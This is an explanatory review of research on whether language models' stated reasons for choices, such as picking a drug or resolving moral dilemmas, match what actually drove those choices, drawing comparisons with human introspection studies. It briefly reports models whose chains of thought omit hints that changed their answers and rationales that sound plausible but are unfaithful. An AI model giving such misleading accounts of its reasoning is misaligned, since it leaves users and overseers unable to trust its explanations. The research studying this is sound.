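# Do AI Systems Reason About Decisions Like Humans? Qualitative and Quantitative Tests of Machine Rationales

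## Rationales and the two ways of testing them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can choose between options and give reasons. A *rationale* is the set of reasons a person or model states for a decision. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study models' rationales to learn how models make decisions and whether people make theirs in the same way. Some researchers read the rationales and sort them by meaning, as a sociologist sorts interview answers. Others collect many choices, use them to estimate which factors influenced the model, and check whether the rationales match those factors.

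*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) asks models to choose between two drugs, A and B. The prompt rates each drug as low, medium or high on four attributes: efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model has to pick the drug that will benefit patients most over five years and then name the single attribute that mattered most, so a complete answer can be as short as "A. Safety."

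That line shows which drug the model chose and the reason it gave, but not what produced the choice. The safety ratings may have decided it. Efficacy may have decided it instead, and the model may have mentioned safety because people so often do when they write about choosing medicines. A model may even prefer whichever drug the prompt lists first, which is why Freedman and Toni showed every pair in both orders.

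### Plausible and faithful rationales

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on software that processes language, calls an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

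Asking readers whether a rationale seems right cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Readers' ratings measure plausibility instead. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored pairs of answers, mostly to mathematical and logical questions, on twelve qualities. People had already picked a favourite from each pair. Plausibility, correctness and completeness were among the best predictors of which answer they preferred. Developers train chatbots partly on preferences of this kind, which favours rationales that sound right. It is much less clear that this training favours accurate reports of what influenced the model.

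Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation is simpler than the process it describes and must leave something out. For example, the answer "A. Safety." gives a one-word rationale, which can hardly describe how four attributes affected the choice. A fairer standard is whether safety supported drug A more than the other three attributes did, which an experimenter can check.

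The timing of a model's reasons also matters. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A *post-hoc explanation* is one that it writes after stating its decision. Language models write a small piece of text at a time, and each new piece depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer but a post-hoc explanation cannot. In the response "A. Safety.", the word "Safety" is a post-hoc explanation because it comes after the letter.

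Neither order guarantees that the explanation is faithful. An explanation that comes after the answer may still be faithful, because the same influences may have shaped both. Reasoning that comes before the answer can omit something that influenced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews experiments in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the chain of thought did not mention the hint. Some of those experiments used reasoning models, which developers train to write extended reasoning before they answer.

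### Three ways to resemble a person

Whether models decide "like humans" depends on whether we compare their choices, the kinds of reasons that accompany those choices, or the underlying process. Researchers have found models that match people on one of these but differ on another.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, gave the same verdict as the human majority in 88 to 89% of them. Their reasons matched people's less well. Whenever a person or model judged an everyday action to be wrong, they also picked one or more of ten principles, such as harm or respectfulness. On a scale from 0 (no principle in common) to 1 (identical picks), two people's picks overlapped by 0.42 on average, and a person's and a model's by 0.35. This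 gap is modest given how much people differed among themselves. The three leading models' picks overlapped with one another by 0.69, so their reasons were much more uniform than people's.

A model can also express humanlike attitudes and then choose differently from people. In earlier experiments, people rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms and avoided betting on an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted both tests for eight models in mid-2024. Every model gave the experts higher trust ratings on average. They then showed each model ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the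 better one in half of the trials, so always betting on the better predictor would have split the bets evenly. The models preferred the algorithm on all six tasks, and backed it in about 70% of bets on predicting students' performance. These are old models, and a trust rating is not a rationale for a particular bet. People are also an imperfect standard of comparison, because their stated attitudes often fail to predict what they do.

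The underlying process is the hardest thing to compare. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, began with a theory of how people shop. According to this theory, people give more weight to quality and less to price when something makes a purchase feel like a treat, and do the reverse when it feels like a routine errand. Sun and colleagues put such cues into prompts and asked twelve models to choose between a standard and a premium product. As the theory predicts, a model was on average more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a treat-like cue as after a practical one.

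Then, for ten of the models, they varied price and quality separately to measure how much each one mattered. Price mattered less and quality more, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. In 62%, only one of the two moved in the human direction, and in 12% both moved the wrong way. So the models' choices shifted in a human-like way through some other process. This conclusion assumes the theory is right about people, because Sun and colleagues did not ask human shoppers the same questions.

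In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models on a guessing game. There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others half the time. The player presses buttons for between two and fifteen rounds, then guesses which button favors red. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. To find out why players lost games, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have guessed right from the same presses. Several models drew conclusions from their evidence as well as people did, or better. Every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, though for one model the difference was too small to be sure of.

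Differences between people and models are more informative here than similarities. If the two respond differently to the same change, their processes must differ in some way, but similar responses could come from many different processes. Sun and colleagues warn against inferring a shared mechanism from matching choices.

### Coding what a rationale means

To compare the reasons that people and models give, researchers first have to convert free text into categories they can compare. *Qualitative coding* does this by sorting passages by meaning into defined categories, according to written rules. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure.

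Suppose the model in the drug task wrote a sentence or two of rationale for each of thousands of decisions. The researchers draw a random sample of 100 rationales and write a codebook that defines each category and gives examples. The "safety" category, for instance, might cover any mention of side effects, toxicity or risk to the patient. Two or more coders then independently code the whole sample, and the researchers measure how often the coders agree.

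Poor agreement between coders often points to a fault in the codebook. Without a rule for such cases, one coder might classify "Fewer patients will give it up because of nausea" as a reason about safety and another as a reason about adherence. The team revises the definitions and repeats the coding. Once agreement is high enough, the coders classify a much larger sample, which the researchers use to estimate how common each kind of reason is, with a margin of error.

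Deductive coding takes its categories from theory before anyone reads the texts, while inductive coding develops them during the reading. Deductive coding makes studies easier to compare, but it can miss a reason that nobody expected, which is a real risk when the writer is a machine. An *LLM judge*, a language model that codes or grades text in place of a human coder, can now do much of the work. Chew and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, often agreed with human coders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

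Raw agreement makes coders look better than they are, because two people who tick boxes at random will often tick the same one. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Say that two coders agree on 80 of 100 rationales, and that each of them put half the rationales under "safety" and half under "other". Sorting at random in those proportions, they would both choose "safety" a quarter of the time and both choose "other" a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

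kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It depends heavily on how much agreement is expected by chance. If each coder had put 90 of the 100 rationales under "safety", chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of about −0.11.

For the same reason, published kappas are not always comparable. In Machidon and colleagues' moral cases, people agreed with each other on 88% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.755 (in a version for several coders). The leading models agreed with the human majority on 88 to 89%, with kappas of about 0.85. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 51% for the people and 22% for the models. But most of the verdicts had only two options, and two coders with similar habits should agree on such verdicts by chance at least half the time.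 The lower figure probably comes from pooling the labels of five different kinds of question. Whatever the cause, the higher kappa is not evidence that models agree with people better than people agree with each other.

Automated coders can disagree badly. Young cites a comparison of three automated methods for judging whether a model's reasoning was faithful, applied to the same 10,276 cases. For one type of hint, agreement between methods fell to a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. Even a high kappa is evidence only that coders read the rationales the same way. Two coders may agree that a rationale appeals to safety without knowing what made the model pick drug A.

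### Estimating what moved the choice

Researchers set the rationales aside and use the choices to estimate *decision weights*. A decision weight is how strongly a difference on one attribute affects the choice. To estimate these weights, researchers fit a statistical model, called a *behavioural model*, to many choices. They also use the model to predict new choices.

Freedman and Toni used a common type, logistic regression. They scored low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and for each attribute subtracted drug B's score from drug A's. Multiply each difference by its decision weight, add up the results and call the total *s*. The probability of choosing A is then

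P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where e is the constant 2.718. A total of zero means an even chance, and the larger the total, the likelier A becomes. (The full formula adds a constant to *s*, which picks up any leaning towards whichever drug carries the label A.)

In an invented example that leaves out the other attributes, a model has a weight of 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety. If drug A is one step better on efficacy and one step worse on safety, then *s* is 1.5 × 1 + 1.0 × (−1) = 0.5, and the probability of choosing A is about 0.62. The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate, so one step of efficacy makes up for a step and a half of safety. Sun and colleagues tested an exchange rate of this kind, between quality and price, when they looked for human-like shifts under their cues.

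The weights aren't known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The researchers then test how well those values predict choices on pairs they held back from the fitting.

The weights also determine each choice's *revealed driver*, the attribute that supported it most according to the behavioural model. In the example, the revealed driver of choosing A is efficacy. A model that chose A there and wrote "safety" would have named the attribute that favoured the other drug, and a careful reader might notice. If A is instead one step better on both attributes, the total rises to 2.5 and the probability of choosing A rises to about 0.92. Safety then supports the choice, but efficacy supports it more, and no reader could tell from the answer "A. Safety." that the stated reason was not the revealed driver.

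Freedman and Toni treat their behavioural model as a reconstruction and do not claim that it directly shows what happens inside the language model. Different internal processes could produce the same weights. Researchers disagree about how much evidence an account of a decision needs before it counts as an explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) requires more than good predictions and convincing rationales.

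Coded text is easy to count, so it is a little misleading to call coding the qualitative method and the estimation of weights the quantitative one, as people often do. Machidon and colleagues, for example, turned the principles that people and models picked into percentages and compared the two profiles. The methods differ in how they use the rationale. Coders interpret it, while researchers who fit behavioural models treat it as a claim and test it against behaviour. Coding might show that 70% of a model's rationales in the drug task appeal to safety, but safety could still have the smallest of the four weights in the model's decisions.

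## How well people's reasons match their choices

People's reasons don't always match their decision weights either. Psychologists have compared people's explanations with their behaviour since at least the 1930s, and their findings range from near-perfect accuracy to none.

### Reasons that come from common theories

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

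In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such sets of words, memorising the pair doubled the rate of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they were just as true of students who had not learned the pair, so they can't explain the difference.

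People also credit influences that had no effect. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either complete or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why?" by judging which causes are plausible. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may just be applying the common belief that good company makes a good party. Her answer may still be correct, since common beliefs about behaviour are often true.

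In a 1931 experiment that fits this account well, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Some participants had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

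If people infer their reasons from common beliefs, an outsider with the same beliefs should identify those reasons just as accurately. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record, whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect the ratings.

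The experimenters found each fact's actual effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who got it with those of readers who did not. They then correlated these effects with the reports. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
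| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows that people have observed their own thinking only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

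Agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks. On intelligence, they might have agreed because both were right, with readers noticing what influenced them and observers relying on common knowledge. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that this confounds the test, and that participants' ideas about what the experimenter expected could have shaped their answers. The shared mistakes on the other three ratings are harder to explain unless both groups drew on the same beliefs. Still, each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact values deserve little weight.

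Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that students who named Tide may have been right that something else mattered more to them than the word pair. They also concede that the experiments can't rule out that people are sometimes accurate, especially if someone alerts them in advance to watch how they think.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

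*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report reaching 315, since they have to hold that number in mind. They can't report how they remembered that 7 times 5 is 35.

Ericsson and Simon separate thinking aloud from explaining. In thinking aloud, a person says whatever is already in mind during the task, or puts a mental image into words. When asked to explain, people often have to infer the answer because they were not attending to the information they need.

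Thinking aloud seems to have little effect on how people think. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people who talked while solving puzzles solved as many as people who worked silently, though they took about 50% longer. Explaining had a larger effect on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. People who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up, stating the reasons silently also reduced the number of moves. Being asked for reasons may therefore change how people solve the puzzle, even if the reasons they give are accurate. The same could happen when a language model has to write its reasons before it answers.

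Ericsson and Simon replied that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions did not require people to remember anything. "Why do you suppose you took more electric shock than average?" prompts people to theorize, since nobody can remember how their thinking differed from that of people in another group. Likewise, readers who never saw the crib passage had no memory of its effect.

Ericsson and Simon also blame long delays between the task and the question. This is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson write that almost all the questions came immediately after the task, often within seconds, and the stocking interviewers asked as soon as people announced a choice. A better explanation, based on Ericsson and Simon's own theory, is that shoppers never attended to position as a reason, so they could not have recalled it even when asked immediately.

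When people attend to a rule, their words can predict their actions very well. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. How well a person's reasons match a particular choice depends on whether they were attending to what influenced it.

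### Explaining a choice that nobody made

The stocking survey shows that position influenced the group's choices, but it can't show which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to detect when individuals gave reasons that could not be true.

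In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. Some had two seconds to decide, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including every trial they might have identified in a later interview raised this to at most 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch.

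Many participants explained their choice by describing the face in the photograph they were handed instead of the one they had picked. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

Three raters then coded the explanations without knowing which photographs the experimenter had switched. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and switched choices. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but in only 5% of those explanations.

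The effect also occurs with products that people can taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the containers before the participants sampled their choice again. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

Johansson and colleagues' experiment shows that people can give a detailed and confident explanation for a choice they never made, so detail and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. The experiment can't establish that people also make up their reasons for ordinary choices, though Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility. Someone holding the wrong photograph may sincerely describe what they find attractive in it, and may have had equally good grounds for the choice they really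 made.

### When people know their own weights

People's reasons match their choices much better in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In the first three of five studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, and reported whether they had used them.

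The researchers fitted behavioural models to each person's choices separately. One model weighed all nine attributes, much as Freedman and Toni's model weighs all four in the drug task. The others included one or more shortcuts. To check the method, they simulated decision-makers with known weights and shortcuts and confirmed that the fitting recovered both.

The full weighing model fitted best for only 40% of participants. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone decided this way, so they probably misjudged how well people who took shortcuts understood their own choices.

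The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding people who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. They identified their whole method correctly in 35%, 36% and 47% of cases, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

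In the task with homes, people's reasons matched their choices better than experts had expected. Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. The group's average prediction for the choice method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

The last two studies made Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers more demanding. Instead of working from a general description, each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The participants got no such bonus but still did better. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were 24 to 35% more likely to identify the correct method.

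This result contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that outsiders should be just as accurate, at least for choices of this kind. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely explanation. But someone who has always hated traffic noise can report that it matters to them without remembering anything about the 100 choices. The researchers tested for such private knowledge by checking whether observers were more accurate when judging people demographically similar to themselves, and found that they were not. This is only weak evidence that private knowledge didn't matter, because demographic similarity is a crude guide to whether two people feel the same way about traffic noise.

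The task also gave people a good chance of being accurate. The attributes were visible and were sensible reasons for choosing a home, and participants were told to pay attention to how they chose. Those instructions may have made the choices more deliberate, much as giving reasons did in the Tower of Hanoi. The questions covered only the listed attributes and the three shortcuts, so they could not show whether people were unaware of an influence like the position of the stockings.

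Even under these conditions, some people reported their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. The researchers tried many measures to predict who would be accurate, including questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves, but none worked.

### Reasons that fit the choice

Outside the laboratory, people give most of their reasons in their own words rather than as ratings on a scale. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had people choose between monetary lotteries and explain their choices in their own words. A language model then sorted the explanations into categories of reasons that the researchers had defined beforehand. The coded reasons fitted the person's choice in 95% of trials.

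Suppose someone can take $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100. They take the $40 and write, "I wanted to be sure of getting something." The LLM judge codes this as a preference for certainty, which favours the $40, so the reason fits the choice. But it would fit just as well if the person had picked the $40 because it was on the left and thought of the reason afterwards. People can usually find a reason for what they think they chose, as Johansson and colleagues' participants did for faces they had rejected.

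The 95% figure is therefore better evidence that the language model coded the explanations accurately than that the stated reasons caused the choices. If the model had often miscoded the explanations, its codes would have matched the choices less often. To find out whether certainty caused the choice, an experimenter could reduce the chance of winning the $40 from 100% to 95% and see whether the person switched to the coin toss.

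Fuławka and colleagues also found that people's reasons depended more on which lotteries they faced than on who they were. They take this as evidence against the assumption, made in many models of choice, that people decide the same way in every situation. Under Nisbett and Wilson's theory, the pattern could instead arise because people share beliefs about which reasons suit which lotteries.

The typical reasons for each problem also predicted choices outside the data used to build the model, about as well as established models did. This is a harder test than fitting choices within that data. But a large guaranteed prize could lead people both to choose it and to write about certainty, even if certainty was not why they chose it.

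Another way to limit how much people invent reasons afterwards is to record them while they are still deciding, as Ericsson and Simon recommend. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* does this with 44,038 transcripts of people talking through risky choices. A language-model analysis of the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic psychological models did. But a person who is already leaning towards an option may reveal that in their words without revealing why.

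The accuracy of people's reasons thus varies a great deal with the task. A model that writes "safety" when efficacy did more to support its choice makes a kind of mistake that people also make, so an unfaithful rationale doesn't by itself show that a model reasons unlike a person. To show that models give less accurate reasons than people, a study would need to have both report how much weight they gave each factor in the same choices, or which cues they used in the same judgments.

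## Coding the reasons models give for moral choices

Moral dilemmas suit qualitative coding because many have no agreed answer and people care about the reasons as well as the verdict. But most researchers have focused on verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgments of human raters. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts.

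Researchers who code these justifications often use a distinction from moral philosophy. A *consequentialist* reason appeals to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. A *deontological* reason appeals to a duty, rule or right, such as the rule against killing an innocent person even to save others.

### Asking models to explain their ethics

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models to explain their moral thinking in their own words. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Gemini, Perplexity and Mistral 7B. They were first given seven general prompts, such as "What is your ethical logic?", and then well-known dilemmas, for which they had to give a decision and their reasons. The models often avoided choosing until pressed.

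In one of the general prompts, Neuman and colleagues described five moral values and asked the models to rank them. All six models put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who helped develop the list, remarked that the models "all lean left", because liberals tend to rank care and fairness higher than conservatives do. The researchers were not convinced, and concluded that the models had worked out which values bring the widest benefits, because they had justified their rankings by appealing to the good of society.

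That conclusion assumes that each model's rationale records how it reached its ranking. But a model that had simply absorbed a left-leaning ranking from its training text could justify it in the same way, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students gave sensible reasons for naming Tide.

The answers to the dilemmas are easier to assess because each reason accompanies a particular choice. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Five of the six models would divert it, and all five said this would reduce harm or increase well-being. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Four of those five models refused to push him, and the main reason they gave was that deliberately killing an innocent person is wrong. People also typically answer the two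 versions differently. These four models gave a consequentialist reason for one decision and a broadly deontological reason for the other, although Neuman and colleagues describe the models' ethics as mainly consequentialist.

Neuman and colleagues' treatment of another dilemma shows why coders need written rules. Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is selling the only drug that could save her for ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it, so Heinz steals the drug. All six models judged the theft justified, which the researchers count as further evidence of consequentialist thinking. Claude gave this reason: "The right to life and prevention of death must take precedence over property rights."

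Coders may label the sentence consequentialist because it mentions "prevention of death" or deontological because it ranks one right above another, depending on whether they are looking for outcomes or rights. A codebook could settle this with a rule such as "code the consideration that the writer treats as decisive". The sentence would then probably be deontological, because the priority of life over property decides the case. Another codebook might allow both labels. Perplexity's reason, that Heinz acted out of compassion and not greed, fits neither theory well because it is a favorable judgment of his character.

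Neuman and colleagues describe no such coding rules and no test of whether a second reader would agree with their coding. In the Heinz case, they seem to have inferred the kind of reasoning from each model's choice, which makes all six models look alike. Coding the reasons separately would have revealed differences between the models.

### Scoring models on Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who made the Heinz dilemma famous, cared less about people's answers than about how they justified them. He proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages. In the lowest two, people obey rules to avoid punishment or think about what serves their own needs. In the middle two, they try to meet other people's expectations and then to uphold law and order. In the highest two, they appeal to individual rights and rules that a society could agree on, and then to universal principles.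 If two people said Heinz should steal the drug, one because he needs his wife and the other because every life has value, Kohlberg would place them at opposite ends of the scale.

Neuman and colleagues described these stages to the models and asked each one to estimate what percentage of its own decisions, and of the human population's, fell at each stage. On average, the estimates put the models' decisions at much higher stages than people's. Nobody checked the models' self-estimates against any actual decisions.

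Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, used an established questionnaire instead, the second version of the Defining Issues Test. It has five stories, including one about a father who considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. For each story, the chatbot chose what the character should do, rated the importance of 12 considerations from 1 to 5, and ranked the four most important. Four chatbots each completed the test ten times in August 2025. The scores divide each chatbot's priorities between three groups of stages:

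| Chatbot | Personal interest (stages 2 and 3) | Existing rules (stage 4) | Rights and principles (stages 5 and 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 | 20.6% | 16.4% | 63.0% |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4% | 20.0% | 57.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8% | 21.8% | 59.4% |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8% | 21.4% | 63.8% |

All four chatbots scored in the test's highest category in every run. Newer versions did not always score higher, since Claude 4.1 ranked considerations of rights and principles lower than Claude 4 did.

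The questionnaire has no free text to code, so coders cannot disagree about it. But it only tests whether a chatbot can recognise a high-stage reason written by someone else. The test is also decades old, so the models may have learned from their training text which answers count as mature. Snoswell and colleagues raise this concern about fixed sets of moral questions in general.

Han and Chua say their work shifts from studying chatbots' decisions to studying the reasoning behind them, but the chatbots rated the considerations after choosing an action, so the ratings are closer to a post-hoc explanation. They show which reasons a chatbot endorses when it sees a list. A chatbot could rank a universal principle first and still have chosen the action for some other reason.

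### One coder and seven codes

Free text lets a model give reasons that no questionnaire lists, but someone must then interpret them. In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen gave five openly available models six long dilemmas, each with three possible actions. They ran every dilemma ten times per model, which produced 300 choices with written justifications. One person trained in ethics then assigned each justification to one of seven codes, including deontology, utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism), care for others, and justice.

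In one dilemma, a software developer notices that a self-driving car seems more likely to hit pedestrians who look elderly or poor. Reporting the problem could delay the product and keep the developer from being promoted. One model chose to report it and wrote, "Prioritizing personal gain over fairness is unacceptable." The coder labelled this justification deontology, and used the label justice for another that also favoured raising the issue: "I have a moral and ethical responsibility to avoid harm or discrimination."

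A second coder could easily have swapped the two labels, because fairness is part of the definition of the justice code and a "moral and ethical responsibility" sounds like a duty. With only one coder, nobody can measure how often two coders would have disagreed. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge the problem and recommend using several coders in future.

One code also changed its meaning during the study. The codebook defines "conflict" as moral uncertainty or unresolved tension, but the example it gives expresses no uncertainty. In the example, the model decides not to tell a friend that her fiancé is an embezzler because a confidentiality agreement forbids it, and calls silence "the most responsible decision". A later description of the code also includes legal caution and avoiding the moral question, which fits the example much better. A second coder working from the original definition would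 probably have exposed the mismatch.

Hota and Jokinen found that models gave different kinds of reasons in different dilemmas. All five models gave utilitarian reasons when they could save more than 50 people on a collapsing bridge by risking three to five hospital patients. Reasons about character were more common in a dilemma about a promotion at work. They conclude that the models lack a coherent moral outlook.

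The evidence for incoherence is weak. It is natural to consider numbers when choosing between 50 lives and five, and to consider what the people are like when choosing between two colleagues. People's reasons also vary with the problem, as Fuławka and colleagues found with lotteries. Incoherence would be a better explanation if a model's reasons changed between two dilemmas that differed only in an irrelevant detail.

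### Sorting hundreds of thousands of rationales

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, coded rationales on a far larger scale with a method they call MoralLens. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail, the car is about to kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which group to save. Each group has one to five people, who vary in age, gender, social status and fitness. For example, the choice might be between one girl and five elderly women. Dozens of models produced 425,600 responses in total.

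To build the codebook, the researchers read about 100 responses and identified 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist and eight as deontological. The consequentialist reasons include saving the most lives, saving whoever has longest to live and saving whoever will contribute most to society. The deontological reasons include treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable, choosing at random and following the law.

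An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the coding. It saw the rationale and the list of categories but not the model's decision, and it listed every category that applied, with the most relevant first. The researchers gave the first reason full weight, the second half weight, the third a third, and so on. They then calculated a score:

score = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

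The score is 1 if all the reasons are consequentialist, −1 if all are deontological and 0 if the two types have equal weight. If the judge lists "save the most lives" first and "treat everyone as equals" second, their weights are 1 and 1/2, so two-thirds of the total weight is consequentialist and one-third is deontological. The score is then 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

The score depends on which theory each category is assigned to, and some assignments are debatable. Utilitarians also count everyone equally, which is why they would save five people over one. A model that writes "every life has equal value, so save the five" is making a single utilitarian argument, but the judge could split it between the two theories. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are blurred.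 The score is therefore more reliable as a measure of the balance between two lists of reasons than as a measure of which philosophy a model follows.

Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. This difference was larger in models that did better on a test of general knowledge. Samway and colleagues suggest that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. But much of the effect may arise simply because "save the most lives" gives no reason to choose between groups of the same size.

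### Reasons before and after the decision

Samway and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a model gives its reasons before or after choosing. They used a prompt for each order and measured how often the models saved the larger group, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Average across models | Reasons first | Decision first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
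| Score for dilemmas about age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Score for dilemmas about gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Score for dilemmas about social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Score for dilemmas about fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Saving the larger group | 0.792 | 0.641 |

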